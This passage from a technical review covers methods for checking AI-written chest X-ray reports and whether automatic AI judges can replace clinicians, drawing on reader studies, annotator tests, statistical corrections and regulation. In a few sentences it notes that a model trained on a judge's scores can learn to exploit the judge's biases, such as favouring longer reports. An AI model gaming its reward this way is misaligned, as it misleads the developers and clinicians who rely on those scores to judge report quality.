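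The readings always came in the same order, with only a short distraction between them. By the third, the radiologists had already interpreted the image twice, so some of the time saved must come from familiarity. Familiarity is unlikely to explain all of it, because the radiologists had also read the image once before they received the list of abnormalities, yet they reported little benefit from the list. The ready-made text probably accounts for most of the time saved. A model trained without GRPO might have saved as much.

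Myronenko and colleagues did not count the errors in the final reports. The radiologists mostly agreed that the model had not biased them towards wrong conclusions, but readers usually don't notice when they accept a false statement. One output mentioned a tube by mistake, and the reader caught it. Another included a shifted windpipe that the reader had overlooked. A safety study would need an independent panel to count how many errors of each kind remain after editing.

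Other studies of AI assistance offer better designs:

- In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists read 50 images with and without help. The unaided reading was equally likely to come first or second, so familiarity did not favour either condition.
- In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI*, six radiologists waited six weeks before reading the same 500 cases with help. The unaided reading still always came first.
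- *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a prospective study with random assignment of 20 radiologists. This makes it possible to measure the effect during routine work.

The size of the saving also depends on how long the task takes without help. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review, cites a study in which draft chest X-ray reports cut reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. That is a larger share of the time than in many efficiency studies, but only 14 seconds per image, compared with the three minutes in Myronenko and colleagues' test. (The study's corresponding author worked for the model's developer.)

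### What still rests on scores

Clinicians have given some support to the claims that UniRG-CXR writes better reports than three competing models and that DPO with random rejected reports improved one model. But the evidence on reward design comes almost entirely from automatic scores. Liu, Zhang and colleagues relied on 1/RadCliQ to show the benefit of combining scores, training in two stages and adding a drift penalty. The comparison of four rewards for RadVLM also used only automatic scores and report length.

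None of the reader studies above compared a fine-tuned model with the same model after reinforcement learning. The UniRG-CXR study could have included the fine-tuned version, which already existed, as a fifth system. The radiologists would have had 25% more reports to read, but the comparison would have shown how much of UniRG-CXR's lead came from the reward.

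## Deciding when an automatic judge can stand in for a clinician

Clinicians cannot read the output of every training run, so developers will keep using automatic judges for decisions that clinicians would otherwise make. Whether this is acceptable depends on the judge's role, which may be to label training data, measure a model's quality, or provide evidence for approving a system for use with patients. Errors have different consequences in each role, and a judge's success in one is weak evidence that it will succeed in another.

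### Training, measuring and approving

The main danger in training is a bias in the judge that the model can learn to exploit, such as higher scores for longer reports. A single wrong label does little harm, and equal leniency towards all drafts of a report cancels out when the drafts are compared.

Leniency matters much more when a judge is used for measurement. If a judge accepts 80% of reports and clinicians would accept only 72%, every figure based on the judge is too high. A developer can estimate this error from a small sample and subtract it. A judge that is more lenient towards one model than another is a harder problem, because it can rank the wrong model first.

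Approving a model requires more than an accurate average score. A model that writes 99 excellent reports and misses a tension pneumothorax in the hundredth may have a better average than a more cautious model. Whoever approves a model needs to know how often such errors occur, in which patients, and whether the radiologist who signs the report would notice them.

In CheXalign, how well a metric measured report quality was a poor guide to how well it worked for training. BERTScore measures report quality poorly but worked surprisingly well for choosing CheXagent's training pairs, while using GREEN, a much better measure, led the model to repeat itself.

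### Comparing the judge with another expert

A raw agreement rate is hard to interpret because experts also disagree with each other. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore compare the judge with a human expert doing the same job. Their test has five steps:

1. At least three experts and the judge label the same outputs, usually 50 to 100 of them.
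2. The tester sets one expert aside and checks, for each output, whether the judge or that expert agrees better with the remaining experts.
3. The tester calculates $\rho^f$, the share of outputs on which the judge did at least as well as the expert, and $\rho^h$, the share on which the expert did at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. A paired t-test checks whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the judge's lower cost.
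5. The tester repeats this for every expert, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three radiologists mark 100 reports as acceptable or not. The judge does better than the first radiologist on 12 reports, worse on 20, and ties on 68, so $\rho^f$ = 0.80 and $\rho^h$ = 0.88. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.2, the test statistic is about −2.1 and the p-value is about 0.02. If the other two comparisons give the same result, the judge passes even though it did worse than every radiologist, but it would fail with $\varepsilon$ = 0.1.

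Calderon and colleagues suggest a leeway of 0.2 when the judge replaces experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers, because replacing an expert saves the most money. In medicine, this gives the judge the most leeway on the tasks where mistakes are likely to do the most harm. They also say the choice should reflect the consequences of mistakes, which is a good reason to use a smaller value in medicine.

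One of the study's ten datasets contained images of skin lesions that students had labelled for signs of melanoma. The models, which are now old, passed on colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A single result for the whole dataset would have hidden this difference, so a radiology judge needs a separate test for each kind of finding.

### Rare errors and the average expert

The test can pass a judge that misses every dangerous error if such errors are rare. Suppose 5 of 100 reports contain a dangerous miss, and all three radiologists spot all five. A judge that never reports a dangerous miss still ties with the radiologists on the other 95 reports. Its $\rho^f$ is 0.95 against a $\rho^h$ of 1.00, so it passes with $\varepsilon$ = 0.2, and even with 0.1.

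Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose weighting each case by the inverse of how common its label is. The five dangerous misses then count as much as the other 95 reports together, $\rho^f$ falls to 0.50, and the judge fails. But the weighting reduces the effective sample size from 100 reports to about 19, so a reliable test requires finding more dangerous misses.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of the test, handles this example better. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each case, replaces one with the judge's label, and measures how the panel's agreement changes. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but works for larger panels. The judge passes if the test can rule out, at the 5% level, a rise of more than 10% in the panel's disagreement. If the radiologists have an alpha of 0.60, the margin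 allows it to fall to 0.56 when the judge replaces one of them. In the example with five dangerous misses, replacing one radiologist with the judge would cut alpha from 1 to 0.48, far outside the margin.

This version also lets different people label different cases, which makes it more practical for busy hospitals, though each case still needs at least three labels. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, none of which included medical images. With a standard prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, the judges passed in 35% of model-dataset pairs. About 100 cases were often enough.

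One dataset, of small photographs of everyday objects, also had known correct labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the human labelers passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works when people are usually right, but it cannot detect an error that the judge shares with them. The test also becomes meaningless when people barely agree, since a judge that guesses at random can pass once human alpha falls below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend a minimum alpha of 0.2.

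Developers who try enough judges can also find one that passes the test. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the original test to the grading of students' answers in economics and medicine. For 90 of 103 grading criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt passed, but only 42% of all combinations did. A developer who picks the best of many combinations should test it again on new cases, because part of its lead over the others will be due to luck.

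### Correcting a judge's average

A judge that fails these tests can still help to measure a model if clinicians score a small random sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the judge's average on a large set and subtract its average error on the sample:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{f}_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (f_j - y_j)$$

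Here $\tilde{f}_i$ is the judge's score for output $i$ in the large set of $N$, and $f_j$ and $y_j$ are the judge's and the clinicians' scores for output $j$ in the sample of $n$. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where $\sigma_{f-y}$ is the standard deviation of the differences between judge and clinicians, and $\sigma_f$ is that of the judge's scores.

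Suppose the judge accepts 80% of 10,000 reports, and clinicians score another 200 with these results:

| | Clinicians accept | Clinicians reject |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 131 | 29 |
| Judge rejects | 13 | 27 |

The judge accepts 160 of the 200 and the clinicians accept 144, a difference of 8 percentage points. The corrected figure is therefore 80% − 8% = 72%. The differences have a standard deviation of about 0.45, which gives a margin of ±6.3 points.

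The correction removes the bias, but the 10,000 automatic verdicts add no precision. The clinicians' 200 labels alone give 72% with a margin of ±6.2 points. The judge disagrees with the clinicians on 42 of the 200 reports, so estimating its error is as imprecise as estimating the model's quality directly. If the judge and the clinicians disagreed on only 18 reports, with the same 8-point difference, the margin would shrink to about ±4.1.

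*PPI++* (2023) addresses this with a weight that reduces the judge's influence when its verdicts are inaccurate. In the example, the best weight is about 0.49, which brings the margin to ±5.6 points. Adding about 48 clinician labels would have the same effect as using the judge this way.

A correction applies only to the model on which the developer measured it. In the table above, the judge accepts 91% of the reports that clinicians accept, but also 52% of those they reject. If these two rates stay the same, the judge's figures for other models would be:

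| Clinicians would accept | Judge accepts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 71% |
| 72% | 80% |
| 85% | 85% |
| 95% | 89% |

The judge overrates weak models and underrates strong ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives the acceptance rate at which the error changes direction, which is about 85% here. Suppose training raises the clinicians' acceptance rate from 72% to 82%. The judge's rate rises only from 80% to 84%. Subtracting the original 8-point gap from 84% gives 76%, so the corrected figure shows a gain of 4 points instead of 10.

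A developer can instead use the two rates to estimate the clinicians' figure from the judge's. This magnifies any error in the estimated rates, so the developer needs many more clinician labels if the judge is close to guessing. The rates may also change between models, especially if one has trained on the judge's verdicts and learned to exploit them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that comparing two models is more fragile than scoring one, because the same correction may not fit both. The safest approach is to have clinicians score a fresh sample for each model.

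### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out the most that any correction of this kind can achieve. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's and the clinicians' verdicts, the judge can multiply the value of each clinician label by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

In the example, $\rho$ is 0.44, so each clinician label used with the judge is worth at most 1.24 labels used alone, however many reports the judge scores. Dorner and colleagues prove that $\rho^2$ cannot exceed 0.5 if the judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses. Each label is then worth at most 2, so the judge saves at most half the labels.

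The proof assumes yes-or-no verdicts, randomly chosen cases and a method that gives an unbiased result for every model. "No more accurate" means that the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds at its task. A similar limit holds for the standard correction when the judge gives probabilities. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the model, the limit doubles to 4.

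The key assumption may not hold for a reference-based judge. Comparing a draft with a radiologist's report is easier than reading an X-ray, and Dorner and colleagues note that larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than the task itself. Current report models also make many errors, so a judge could be more accurate than they are. In the example above, the judge assesses 79% of the reports correctly and the model succeeds on 72%, so the limit of 2 does not strictly apply, but the judge still saves only about a fifth of the labels.

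Whether a judge can stand in for a clinician also depends on what counts as the truth. A good judge can be very accurate when the aim is to match the report on file, but if the aim is to describe the image correctly, it inherits every omission in that report. As report models approach the quality of the reference reports, such a judge loses its advantage, and the limit of 2 becomes relevant.

High agreement does not guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of clinician labels needed. If clinicians accept 90% of a model's reports and the judge accepts 90% at random, they agree 82% of the time, but their verdicts are uncorrelated and the judge saves no labels. Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge with 90% agreement can misestimate a model's score by 10 points in either direction. Without a correction, it could rank two models in the wrong order even if their true scores differ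 by almost 20 points.

### Model raters and physicians in a German study

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) compared nine AI judges with ten physicians. Five models each answered 3,800 fill-in-the-blank questions from flashcards that German medical students use for exams. The judges and physicians then marked the answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained. All ten physicians rated the answers to the same 200 questions, and at least two rated the answers to each of the others.

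On the shared questions, the comparison resembled the alternative annotator test. On average, a physician's ratings had a kappa of 0.709 with the majority view of the other nine. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the majority view of all ten. The next best, GPT-5.4 Mini, reached 0.616, and the weakest, a model with 4 billion parameters, reached 0.327. The best combination of five judges did no better than Gemini 3 Flash alone.

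The best judge was therefore about as reliable as one more physician, but the task was much easier than judging a radiology report. The answers were single terms, there were no images, and both the judges and the physicians saw a reference answer. Most of the judges that had also answered the questions favoured their own answers.

Even on this simple task, physicians often disagreed. In the larger part of the dataset, the first two ratings produced no majority for 2,770 of 18,000 answers (15%), so another physician had to rate them. This disagreement limits what any label can show, because when two physicians rate an answer differently, a judge that agrees with one of them has not clearly made a mistake.

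A judge would be safer if it passed cases it was unsure about to a clinician. The instructions told physicians and judges to abstain if they lacked the expertise to rate an answer. The physicians' median abstention rate rose from 2.7% for the easiest group of questions to 13.7% for the hardest. Seven of the nine judges abstained on at most about 0.5% of answers, and the two that agreed best with the physicians never abstained. The other two, the smallest models, abstained on 4% and 6% of answers, but their rates did not rise steadily with difficulty.

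A hospital therefore cannot assume that a judge will refer answers to clinicians just because the prompt allows it. Frequent referrals help only if they pick out the answers on which the judge is more likely to disagree with physicians. Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the physicians on about 12% of answers, or 120 in 1,000. If it referred 100 of those 1,000 answers at random, about 12 would be disagreements, and the rate among the rest would stay at 12%. If the 100 included 60 of the disagreements, the rate among the remaining 900 would fall to 6.7%.

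A developer can test whether a signal of doubt helps find the judge's errors by ranking cases by that signal and checking whether the errors cluster among the most doubtful cases. The signal might be the probability the judge assigns to its verdict, a change of verdict on a second run, or disagreement between judges. None of these signals reveals an error that a judge makes confidently every time.

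### Where expert hours do most

Experts can write criteria that a judge applies many times. For OpenAI's HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, about ten for each. Most apply to a single conversation, so new cases need new criteria. A judge can reuse general rules on new cases. Heart and lung radiologists helped set CRIMSON's weights once, and the same weights can be used to score any number of chest X-ray reports. But a mistake in a general rule affects every report, so clinicians also need to check how the judge applies it.

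Auditing a sample reveals such mistakes. For *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), 17 specialist radiologists from ten institutions checked disease labels that a language model had extracted from reports. They saw the X-ray and the suggested labels, but not the report, and chose "agree all", "agree mostly" or "disagree". This is probably much faster than labeling each image from scratch, and it tests the labels against the image instead of the text. But a suggested list may lead readers to overlook findings it omits, so some images should be shown without suggestions.

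Random audits are inefficient for rare errors. If a dangerous miss occurs in 1% of reports, collecting 50 examples to test a judge on would take about 5,000 randomly chosen reports. It takes less work to search for likely cases, for example among patients whose later CT scan showed a disease that the X-ray report did not mention. Radiologists can then confirm the cases on the original X-ray. They should still read some random reports, because a targeted search misses the kinds of errors it wasn't designed to find.

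The best use of experts' time depends on why they disagree with the judge. If experts disagree among themselves about whether a faint opacity is worth reporting, more labels will not settle the question, and they would do better to agree on a rule. If they all recognise a collapsed lung but the test set contains only three cases, more examples would help far more than another round of general ratings. For a team that already has a large archive of reports, the best use of expert time is probably labelling rare and dangerous findings, because archives and average scores are least informative about them.

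### What regulators require

Regulators focus on how developers establish the correct answer. In its guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in radiology images, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks developers to explain what their reference standard is based on, such as a biopsy, a follow-up examination or expert clinicians' readings. If clinicians provided it, developers should describe the clinicians' qualifications, how they reached a decision and how much their readings varied. The same questions apply to software that drafts whole reports, although the guidance was not written for it.

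Philipp and colleagues note that clinical AI in the European Union may fall under both the high-risk rules of the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation, which requires a clinical evaluation with sufficient clinical evidence. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

Neither EU law sets a level of agreement at which an AI judge may replace a clinician. A developer who used an AI judge's verdicts as the reference standard would still have to show that the verdicts were correct, which would require clinicians, biopsies or patient follow-up. An archive of routine reports is also a weak reference standard on its own, because such reports leave out many findings.

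### A decision table

The table applies these considerations to common tasks. Its agreement figures come from the tests described in this and earlier sections, so developers should replace them with results for their own judge and patient population.

| Task | Type of reference | Harm of an error | Judge's tested agreement | Shift from the tested population | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing training pairs for chest X-ray reports | Report on file | Small for one label, large if errors follow a pattern | Tau of 0.18 (GREEN) to 0.52 (RadMatch) on model-written reports | Grows as training changes the reports | Use the judge, with held-out metrics and regular reading |
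| Marking short text answers | Reference answer | Moderate | Kappa of 0.69, against 0.71 for a physician | Longer answers, other languages | Use the judge, with clinicians checking a sample |
| Comparing two versions of a report model | Clinician-scored sample for each version | The worse version goes forward | Measure it separately for each version | The new version makes new kinds of error | Use the judge with a correction |
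| Scoring reports on body CT | Report on file | Moderate to high | Tau of 0.35 for CRIMSON, against 0.40 between radiologists | Large for rules made for chest X-rays | Test again locally before any use |
| Judging answers about images without a reference | None | The judge accepts plausible false findings | Kappa of 0.48 on clinical findings | Unfamiliar diseases and scanners | Let clinicians decide; use the judge only to sort cases |
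| Finding rare, dangerous misses | Images reread by radiologists, or follow-up | Severe | Seldom measured | Rare diseases are often absent from test sets | Let clinicians label; use the judge to suggest cases |
| Approving a system for patients | Expert panel, biopsy or follow-up | Severe | Not sufficient, however high | Test cases must match the intended patients | Let clinicians and regulators decide |
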